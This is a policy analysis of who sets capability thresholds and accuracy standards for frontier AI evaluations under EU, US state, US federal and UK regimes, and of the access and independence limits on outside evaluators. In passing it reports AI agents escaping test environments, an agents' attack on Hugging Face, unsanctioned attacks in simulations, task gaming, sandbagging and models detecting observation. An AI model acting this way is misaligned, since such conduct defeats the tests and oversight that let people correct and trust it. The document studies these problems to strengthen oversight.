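A regulator can make companies publish such a figure, or choose the figure itself, only if the law gives it that power. How much power it has depends on who writes the capability threshold, who decides how sure the developer must be, and who can overrule the developer's decision. The European Union has the most detailed rules and the strongest formal powers, but even there developers write the thresholds and nobody has set a number for the required confidence.

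### The duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers (the Act's term for developers) of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are risks that could have a significant effect across the EU, for instance on public health or security. The article sets no capability threshold or pass mark.

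The Act does contain a number for deciding which models fall under these duties. It presumes a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code of Practice. A regulator can check this figure fairly easily, but it determines only who has to run evaluations and doesn't affect whether a model passes them.

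Article 56 leaves the details to codes of practice. It requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to aim for codes with clear commitments, including key performance indicators where appropriate. A code could therefore contain numerical standards for evaluations.

The existing Code is voluntary, and the European Commission says it creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A provider that does not sign must still meet Article 55 in some other way. Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the safety chapter, state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. To fine a signatory over a poor evaluation, the Commission would have to show that the provider broke the Act, and the Code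 is the best available guide to what the Act requires.

### Measure 4.1: the provider writes the threshold

Under Measure 4.1, each provider divides a risk into tiers, explains how it will use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and justifies that method. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though the provider may add other factors, such as how the model tends to behave. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached.

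These conditions limit the provider's choice somewhat. OpenAI concluded in September that Astra had reached Critical, the highest cyber level in its own framework. OpenAI now appears to need a higher tier in the framework it gives the AI Office, unless that framework already has one. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons could also fail the condition that tiers be measurable, because evaluators can measure it only in part.

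The provider must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but it doesn't have to use numbers. One of the Code's examples of an acceptable estimate is a table entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. An official could not apply the decision rule using this entry, because "unlikely" might mean 20% to one reader and 1% to another.

Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin. The provider must allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for weak elicitation, and for attackers who get round the safeguards. It must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. This gives providers a reason to keep records of past underestimates, which they would need to size the margin properly. But the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk, and it defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose.

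How often a provider wrongly clears a model depends on the number of test tasks as well as the margin. Suppose a tier begins at a 50% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and two providers each apply a ten-point margin by clearing only models that score 40% or less. If a model's true success rate is 50%, a provider using 100 independent tasks would wrongly clear it in about 3% of tests, and a provider using 25 would do so in about 21%. Both could still report the same tier and margin.

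### Measure 4.2: the provider applies the threshold

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it can't determine this, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks before going ahead. Where necessary, it must also keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it.

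This measure requires a provider to determine that the risk is acceptable before going ahead, so inconclusive evidence is not enough. It also covers development and internal use, so it addresses problems like the agents' attack on Hugging Face. But the provider judges the evidence itself, so a company with a relaxed accuracy standard can go ahead where a stricter company would run more tests.

Before placing a model on the market, the provider must write a report for the AI Office that justifies the decision, gives the safety margins and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The provider must also say whether outsiders influenced the decision, and its framework must describe any process by which governments or others can influence such decisions. The framework may state that no such process exists. Measure 4.2 does not require the provider to wait for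 the AI Office's approval.

The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like but not to check the scoring. If the provider had wrongly scored 10% of its runs as failures, there would be a 59% chance that none of the five came from those runs. With 29 samples, the chance would fall below 5%. The AI Office can request more samples, and it probably should for any evaluation with a result close to the threshold.

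### Appendix 3: what a good evaluation looks like

Appendix 3 comes closest to an accuracy standard. It applies to the full assessment before a model goes on the market, not to the lighter tests that providers run during development. Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, all defined in the Code's glossary.

Internal validity means that the results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of flaws in method that could undermine them. Providers cannot take the first part literally, because more runs would always make the results more accurate. The glossary lists ways to demonstrate internal validity, including large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, repeated tests under different conditions, and precautions against the test appearing in the model's training data. A provider that followed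 them all would be doing better than most published benchmarks, but they are only examples, and the glossary doesn't specify how large a sample or how much power a test needs. Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size, so requiring a minimum power at the capability threshold would have set a minimum sensitivity, at least with respect to random error.

External validity means that the results are a suitable guide to how the model would behave outside the test. A provider might show this by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. For example, AISI reported that its simulated corporate network had no active defenders. Such disclosure helps a provider meet the definition, but the definition doesn't specify how large a difference must be before the provider should stop relying on the test.

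Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A provider could demonstrate it through outside replication or by securely giving the AI Office its data and code. Checking reproducibility catches careless scoring and lucky runs, but it would not catch an evaluation that uses the wrong tasks, because that evaluation would give the same wrong answer every time.

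The rules on elicitation are stricter. Providers must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise both under-elicitation and deliberate underperformance by the model. At a minimum, they must match what the relevant attackers could get out of the model, as well as the tools and software that ordinary users are likely to have. This standard is useful because critics can investigate whether a provider met it, for example by looking for methods that criminals use but the provider never tried. However, Barnett and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that evaluations could yet match a well-resourced state, and the appendix doesn't specify how a provider should deal with attackers it cannot match.

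Appendix 3 also covers evaluators' qualifications and resources. Suitable evaluators might have a relevant doctorate or three years of experience in the field. They need adequate computing power, staff and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to design, run and analyse most evaluations. That would be more than enough for an automated cyber test, but the laboratory trial with novices lasted from June to August.

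Providers must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or they cannot find suitable ones after an early search, for instance a public call open for 20 business days. A provider that finds no suitable evaluator must take the additional uncertainty into account when it judges the risk. The Code doesn't specify by how much, so a provider might add five points to its safety margin or only mention the uncertainty in its report.

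### The missing error rate

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 and Appendix 3 set no maximum acceptable probability of missing a dangerous capability, and no minimum sensitivity, confidence level or number of attempts.

The drafters used numbers elsewhere. In the part on security, they require providers to plan for, at a minimum, outside attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They also require encryption of at least 256 bits for stored model weights. If a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must send a first report within two days of learning of this.

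The Code could have described the evaluator's task in a similar way. For example, it could have required an evaluation to have a 95% chance of detecting a model exactly at the provider's own threshold, assuming that the tasks are representative. Providers would still have chosen the threshold and the tasks, but a test with ten attempts and a 10% threshold would not have met the requirement, since it detects such a model only 65% of the time.

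The Code comes closest to a common benchmark when it defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, beyond "best practice". Best practice is whatever providers of the most advanced models accept as the best approach at the time, so if they all accepted small samples, small samples would be best practice. A provider that used the state of the art would have to go further, but the AI Office would first have to show where the forefront was. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. That seems right, but the chapter discusses error only in words and gives no figures for it.

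### What the Commission may do since 2 August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the AI Office's powers to request documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. The evidence the Office needs depends on which of these powers it uses.

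| Step | What has to come first |
|---|---|
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Consultation of the AI Board, which represents the member states. Either the information from the provider is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk |
| Ask for measures to reduce a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
| Ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | A judgement that this is "necessary and appropriate" |
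| Keep a model off the market for the time being | Urgency because of a risk of serious damage, and a first-sight finding that the provider broke the Act |
| Fine a provider (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the provider to answer the preliminary findings |

The power to evaluate matters most for accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, adds that access can include the weights and everything the provider's own employees can access. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which would help stop the provider from training its next model on the Commission's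 tests.

With this access, officials can decide for themselves how many attempts to run and how much effort to put in. They could set an accuracy standard for their own evaluations now without amending any law, though neither Article 92 nor the July regulation requires them to.

It is less clear when a result justifies an order. Suppose a provider reported that its model failed all 20 attempts at a cyber task, and the Commission's experts, using better tools, then saw it succeed in six of 20. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. If the provider's own threshold was a 10% success rate, the new result is good evidence that the model is above it. But the provider broke the rules on elicitation only if those better tools were already state of the art when it ran its test. Officials could therefore have strong proof that the model was dangerous but little that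 the provider had done anything wrong.

*Article 93*, as reproduced by the European Commission, lets the Commission request safeguards when it has concerns about a risk, and a recall when one is necessary and appropriate. Neither request requires proof of a breach, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine under Article 101. If the provider offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding. It could use this route to obtain a precise accuracy standard from one company, such as a promise to run 300 independent attempts before each release.

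The emergency power, by contrast, requires a finding of a breach, though a prima facie finding is enough. If a new model seemed dangerous but its provider had followed every procedure, the Commission would therefore have to rely on Article 93.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.5 billion. Such fines could narrow the gap between the cut-off that suits a developer and the one that suits everyone else, but only in proportion to the chance that the Commission can prove a breach.

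### What the Commission has done

The Commission has begun by requesting information from providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets, one on copyright and one on safety. The safety questions covered security, independent external evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may conduct its own evaluation.

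Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she also said that the Commission had sent the companies guidelines for carrying out an external evaluation. Her reason was that models have become harder to assess, and that assessing them takes great expertise and enough time. If the guidelines cover sample sizes or elicitation, they may be the closest thing yet to an accuracy standard written by a regulator.

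The Commission's tone sharpened after the incidents of the summer. On 11 September a spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that formal investigations were possible.

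The AI Office has also been preparing to judge evaluations. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and is working on a scoring system for external evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Call for participants* announces an AI Office workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside a company for long periods. A panel of independent scientists, whose alerts can prompt an evaluation under Article 92, held its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

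None of these steps involves testing a model or telling a provider how much error is acceptable. That is not surprising after four months, and a regulator that doesn't yet know how many incidents have occurred has reason to begin with these steps. But the Commission has not yet used the strongest powers in the table, and nobody knows what evidence it would consider enough to use them.

### What technical standards could add

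The Code is partly a stopgap, because Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, as far as the standard covers the provider's duties.

A standard could contain the statistical details the Code lacks. It could require providers to report an upper limit on a model's success rate at 95% confidence, to correct that limit for related tasks, and to calculate in advance how likely the test is to miss a model at the threshold. Engineers are used to such standards, and a committee can revise one without amending the Act.

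Two problems would remain. Developers would probably have a large part in writing the standard, because they employ many of the people with the relevant expertise. If the standard was weak, the presumption of compliance would still help a provider that met it, because the Commission would have to show why meeting it was not enough. A standard that fixed the number of attempts but neglected elicitation could leave the public worse off than the Code's state-of-the-art requirement.

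### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework and follow it.

The developer writes its own thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and its framework must describe how it defines and assesses them. The framework must also describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards, uses the assessment results in deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and uses third parties to assess risks. Before or at release, the developer publishes a report summarizing its assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying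 so.

The law sets a numerical threshold for severity but not for probability. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways, such as through expert-level help with a biological weapon. The only requirement for probability is that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The law has no requirements for sample size, elicitation or error rates.

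SB 53 does not let any state agency block a release. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A developer that claimed to have ruled out a capability after ten failed attempts might risk such a suit, but the law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The court would then have to decide whether ten failed attempts were a reasonable basis for the claim.

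Because developers must follow their own frameworks, the law makes precise promises legally riskier than vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to run at least 300 independent attempts before it clears a model, and another promises to use expert judgement. If the first runs only 250, the attorney general can prove the violation from its records, but if the second runs ten, there may be no violation. A cautious lawyer would advise the first developer to take the number out. Requiring every developer to state a number, while letting each choose its own, would remove this incentive.

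### New York and other state proposals

New York nearly took a different approach. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. Together, these rules would have let a court decide after the fact whether an evaluation had been good enough, and preserved the evidence for that decision.

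Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. As in California, developers write the framework, set its thresholds and decide how much confidence to require. New York adds a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The law takes effect in January 2027.

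Two California bills introduced in 2025 focused on who judges evaluations. As introduced, SB 813 would have let private bodies designated by the attorney general certify models, and given developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits over harm. Those bodies could have set an accuracy standard. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors with rules on their conduct. A register can exclude auditors who are dishonest or not independent, but registered auditors would still need a standard to audit against.

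### The federal government

The federal body with the most relevant expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. It tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. It cannot demand a model, set a binding threshold or stop a release.

CAISI can influence the quality of evaluations through guidance. In January 2026 it published draft practices for automated benchmark tests, which cover how to define a test's purpose, run the test and report the statistical uncertainty. The EU's Code mentions this kind of content only as examples. Developers are free to ignore the guidance, but it could gain some legal force through California's SB 53, which makes developers describe how they take account of national standards. A developer that claims to follow the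 guidance but doesn't may have to answer to the state's attorney general.

The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it with President Trump. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee in each company. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own evaluation procedures. This is useful where the procedures are precise, but almost any decision would comply with a procedure that tells the company to weigh all the evidence and decide.

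The federal government has nevertheless overruled a developer. Its June directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days, much faster than any procedure in the EU's Act. Neither CAISI's guidance nor the accord requires officials to meet a standard of evidence before they issue another such directive. A developer therefore cannot know in advance what evaluation would satisfy them, and critics like Stamos have no written standard by which to judge the decision. The government can stop a release without stating how sure it has to be, which is the same defect as in a developer's decision to clear one on "holistic judgment".

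### The United Kingdom

AISI has no statutory powers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament entitles it to demand access to a model, set a capability threshold or prevent a release. The government said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but it has not yet introduced a bill.

AISI therefore tests models by agreement with their developers. It chooses its methods and decides how much confidence to place in its results, as it did with Mythos Preview. The developer decides what to do with AISI's conclusions.

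The arrangement has worked better than its legal basis would suggest. AISI has tested leading models before release and published results unflattering to their developers, such as Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. Developers have reasons to cooperate, since AISI can run tests they can't easily run themselves and they value its approval. But a developer with a lot to lose from a particular test can refuse, or give access too late for a large test, and AISI could not compel the developer to cooperate. Published results may therefore make developers as a whole look better than they are, because the developers most worth testing could avoid it.

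A law that gave AISI a right of access would remove this weakness, but it would not create an accuracy standard by itself, as the EU's experience shows.

### Should the law contain a number?

Lawmakers have good reasons for general wording, mainly that methods change quickly. If a law had prescribed the original CyberSecEval 2 procedure, an evaluation of GPT-4 Turbo that followed it would still have complied after Naptime showed how much the procedure underestimated the model. A duty to use the state of the art becomes stricter automatically when someone finds a better method. The EU's Code describes the assessment of these models as an evolving challenge and calls for interpretation in light of its purpose, so that a provider can't use a literal reading to avoid its obligations.

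A numerical requirement could also be impossible to verify. If a law demanded a sensitivity of 96%, nobody could show that an evaluation met it, because too few models are known to be dangerous. The regulator would have to restrict every model or accept claims it couldn't check. Requirements that can be checked are easier to game. For example, a developer could meet a requirement for 300 attempts by using variations on a few exercises.

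The case against general wording is that a breach is hard to prove. If the Commission believes that a provider's ten attempts were too few, the provider can reply that the Code requires only a sample that is "large enough", that its competitors use similar numbers, and that each attempt cost thousands of euros in computing. It will easily find an expert who agrees. To impose a fine, the Commission must also show that the provider was at least negligent, which is difficult when reasonable people disagree about what the duty was. A regulator that expects to lose may not bring the case, which in practice leaves the provider to set the standard.

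General wording may also postpone disputes over whether an evaluation is sufficient until an official or a judge looks at a model that millions of people have already used. A numerical standard lets the developer and the regulator both check this before release.

Both sides are partly right because they are talking about different parts of an evaluation. Prompts, tools and tasks go out of date within months, so a law that named them would soon do harm. But the statistics of repeated attempts, including the rule of three, stay the same for every model and prompting method. Lawmakers could leave the methods unspecified and still require each developer to state, before testing, what result would count as reaching the threshold, how many independent attempts it will make, and how likely the test is to miss a model exactly at the threshold.

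Such a rule would not catch weak elicitation or unrepresentative tasks, so the general duty to use the state of the art would still be needed. But a regulator could easily see whether a developer had stated the figures and kept to them, and if it considered a 35% chance of a miss too high, it could say so before the model was released. In the EU, the AI Office could propose the rule when it reviews the Code, which it does at least every two years. California and New York would probably have to amend their laws. In the UK and at the federal level in the US, the evaluators could only ask developers to adopt it.

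The table gives the position as it stands.

| Regime | Who writes the capability threshold | Who writes the required confidence | Who can overrule the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer, within the Code's conditions if it has signed | The developer, subject to general duties such as state-of-the-art testing | The Commission, which can have a model restricted or recalled |
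| California (SB 53) | The developer | The developer | Nobody before release. The attorney general can sue afterwards |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | The developer | The developer | Nobody before release. The state can seek fines afterwards |
| US federal level | The developer | The developer, with voluntary guidance | Not CAISI or the accord's auditors, though the government has used a directive |
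| United Kingdom | The developer | The developer. AISI decides only for its own tests | Not AISI |

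## What independent evaluators can and cannot set

Like AISI, private evaluators such as METR and SecureBio decide how sure they want to be of their results. But the developer usually decides what to do about their findings, and often how much time the evaluators get, which versions of the model they see and what they may publish. An evaluator that sets itself a high accuracy standard may therefore lack the time or model access to meet it.

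### What evaluators decide

An outside evaluator normally chooses the tasks, gives the model its tools, decides how much effort to put into elicitation and writes the scoring rules. These choices can matter more than the number of runs. For instance, scoring cheating differently changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of at least 24.

The evaluator also decides how to express its confidence. AISI stated its finding on Mythos Preview as a minimum and named the conditions its test had left out. METR more often adds a judgement about risk to its measurements. For example, it called the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low and reported which way most of the researchers leaned about the threshold.

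Both evaluators are careful, but neither gave a probability that it had missed a dangerous capability. An official whose cut-off is 1% has to guess whether "low" means 5% or 0.5%. An evaluator could instead report a 2% to 10% chance that the model is above the threshold. That range would be a judgement, since nobody can measure sensitivity directly, but without it the official has to make the same judgement while knowing less about the test.

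Evaluators can also be frank about the weaknesses of their own work. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Readers who know this can give the details of the investigators' report less weight than its main findings.

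### What they leave to the developer

Evaluators rarely choose the capability threshold. They may compare a model with the developer's threshold, as METR did for Anthropic's July models, or decline to, as METR did for Claude Opus 5.5. They can publicly disagree with the developer's verdict or its decision about release, but they can't overrule either. Their main leverage is refusing to give a reassuring result, which only works if people notice the refusal.

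Developers also control the timetable. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but got only four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the companies "can almost dictate terms".

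### How access limits accuracy

Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels, which they match to the EU Code's terms for good practice.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Send prompts and read answers and reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | Also fine-tune on the evaluator's own data, and see how probable the model considers each word | Also read and change the model's internal states, and fine-tune towards an objective of the evaluator's choice |
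| Information | The model's standing instructions and tools, the dangerous topics in its training data, its safeguards, and brief statements about the developer's own tests | Also the settings used in deployment and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests | Also full internal reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
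| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Cases where the release depends on the result |
| Term in the EU Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

Deeper access reduces false negatives because it gives evaluators more ways to find an ability. Suppose a model answers a dangerous question correctly 2% of the time. An evaluator who can only ask the question ten times will see ten wrong answers in about 82% of tests. If the evaluator knows the right answer and can see the model's probabilities, a single query may reveal the 2%. This works best for short answers, since a long cyberattack can succeed in many ways. For such tasks, fine-tuning may help more, because it can bring out abilities that prompting does not. Access to the model's internal states might also help evaluators detect sandbagging.

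Information about a model helps an evaluator interpret its failures. For example, a model may fail a biology question because it lacks the knowledge or because its standing instructions tell it to avoid the subject. An evaluator who can't read those instructions may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. The developer's own results are also useful, since a large difference between them and the evaluator's results suggests that someone has made an error. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. This gave the findings some support, but the results would also have agreed if both organizations had used weak elicitation.

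Lack of time probably harms elicitation more than it limits sample size. Testers can run hundreds of automated attempts overnight, but they may need days to notice that a tool was broken, repair it and start again. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt existing ones or repeat those that failed. Outside evaluators had about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had four days with Astra, well short of the 20 business days that even Access Level 1 requires. During longer testing, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so that evaluators end up testing a different version from the one it releases.

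A developer can partly make up for a shortage in one area with more of another. For instance, access to the model's probabilities allows precise estimates from fewer runs. But some hidden behaviours are very hard to find through prompts alone, however much the evaluator knows about the training data.

Developers have reasons to limit access, because evaluators could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and a dishonest one could use a model without refusals to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, secure rooms and confidentiality agreements, and that Access Level 2 is clearly feasible. As of January 2026, however, no outside evaluator had tried the deepest level of access on a closed commercial model, even though that level is best suited to decisions that depend on the result.

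The three levels are defined by what evaluators get, with no estimate of how many dangerous models they would miss at each. Researchers could estimate this by giving two teams the same models with deliberately hidden abilities, one team with Access Level 1 and the other with Access Level 2, and comparing how many each team uncovers. If the difference were small, developers would have a good argument for withholding the deeper access from evaluators.

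### What a report should disclose

Evaluators have more influence over how they and developers report results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Several of them work at METR or SecureBio, and they consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They ask a report to cover:

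- the threat that the test concerns, a sample question and answer, and the results that would rule the capability in or out,
- the number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed,
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the elicitation methods,
- average or best scores, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under other test conditions,
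- how people scored on the same test and how the testers recruited them, or why a human comparison would not make sense, and
- the overall conclusion, what would have proved it wrong, whether the testers registered this in advance, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

If a detail could help an attacker, the developer can leave it out of the public report and show it to an independent body, which then confirms in the report that it has seen the detail.

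Several of these items would reveal an otherwise hidden accuracy standard, such as the score that would rule out a capability. The time left to interpret the results also matters, because a team that gets them the day before a launch is unlikely to stop the launch.

STREAM covers the quality of the report, not the quality of the test. A developer could disclose that it ran ten attempts with poor prompts, give the correct confidence interval and do well on the checklist. An official would know from the report that the developer ran only ten attempts, but would still have to decide whether that was too few.

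OpenAI's system card for Astra includes several of the items STREAM recommends, such as confidence intervals and scores for human experts. But in September 2026, 13 months after STREAM was proposed, Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall". System cards can still include little detail about how developers or evaluators reached a result.

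Some evaluators have also adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which they work. It includes questions about each evaluation's conditions and about conflicts of interest, and it states that independent evaluators often need at least 20 business days. SecureBio had only four days with Astra. The standard didn't get it more time, but SecureBio disclosed the short access period to readers in its AEF-1 statement.

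### Evaluators' doubts about their own science

Better access and fuller reports would help less if the tests were poor, and many evaluators worry that they are. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure that results reveal much about a model outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks researchers have not yet learned how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI well. Testing agents that use tools, or groups of agents, adds more sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. Greenblatt wrote after the Hugging Face investigation that researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together.

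Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models recognise their situation so well that people are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching. If he is right, the problem will get worse as models improve, and longer tests and larger samples won't solve it.

Despite these doubts, Stosz considers the tests among the best evidence the industry has on safety. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models, when they game a task, are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. He is more confident about that question than about evaluations in general. An evaluator can know a lot about one question and little about another, so stating confidence separately for each finding is more useful than stating it once for a whole report.

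### Who pays and who chooses

The doubts about the science are easier to address if evaluators are free to express them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, says evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want developers to let them back in (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)). An evaluator in that position might soften the wording or leave out a weak signal without readers being able to tell.

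Refusing payment reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their staff beyond free use of their products. It has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people who work there. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power and AI evaluation for the British government, thinks such ties are hard to avoid because people with the necessary expertise will have met during their careers. Disclosing these ties and keeping staff with the closest ones off the affected projects is probably more practical than trying to avoid them altogether.

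A developer that chooses its evaluator can also shop for a favourable result. Suppose three evaluators each catch 90% of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. If the developer hires all three but publishes only the most favourable report, a dangerous model passes whenever any one of them misses it, and the chance of that rises from 10% to 27%. If the developer has to publish all three reports and treats any alarm as decisive, the chance falls to 0.1%, though false alarms become more common. The evaluators are equally accurate in both cases. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank, compares this to the bond market before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

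### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. This could give evaluators much of the time and information they lack, but so far the companies have kept the promise to different degrees.

Anthropic began with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. It admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint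 business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

The arrangement with METR is more convincing. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions.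 METR may object to these in public without revealing the redacted content. This right to object is a useful safeguard, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of its AI research.

Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic now plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, including SecureBio, need its approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. An outside opinion would be especially valuable there because Anthropic relied heavily on judgement to reach its verdict on Mythos 5 in that field. But if no critical review appears, readers won't know whether SecureBio had no criticism or Anthropic withheld its approval. Anthropic has said it will consider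 giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

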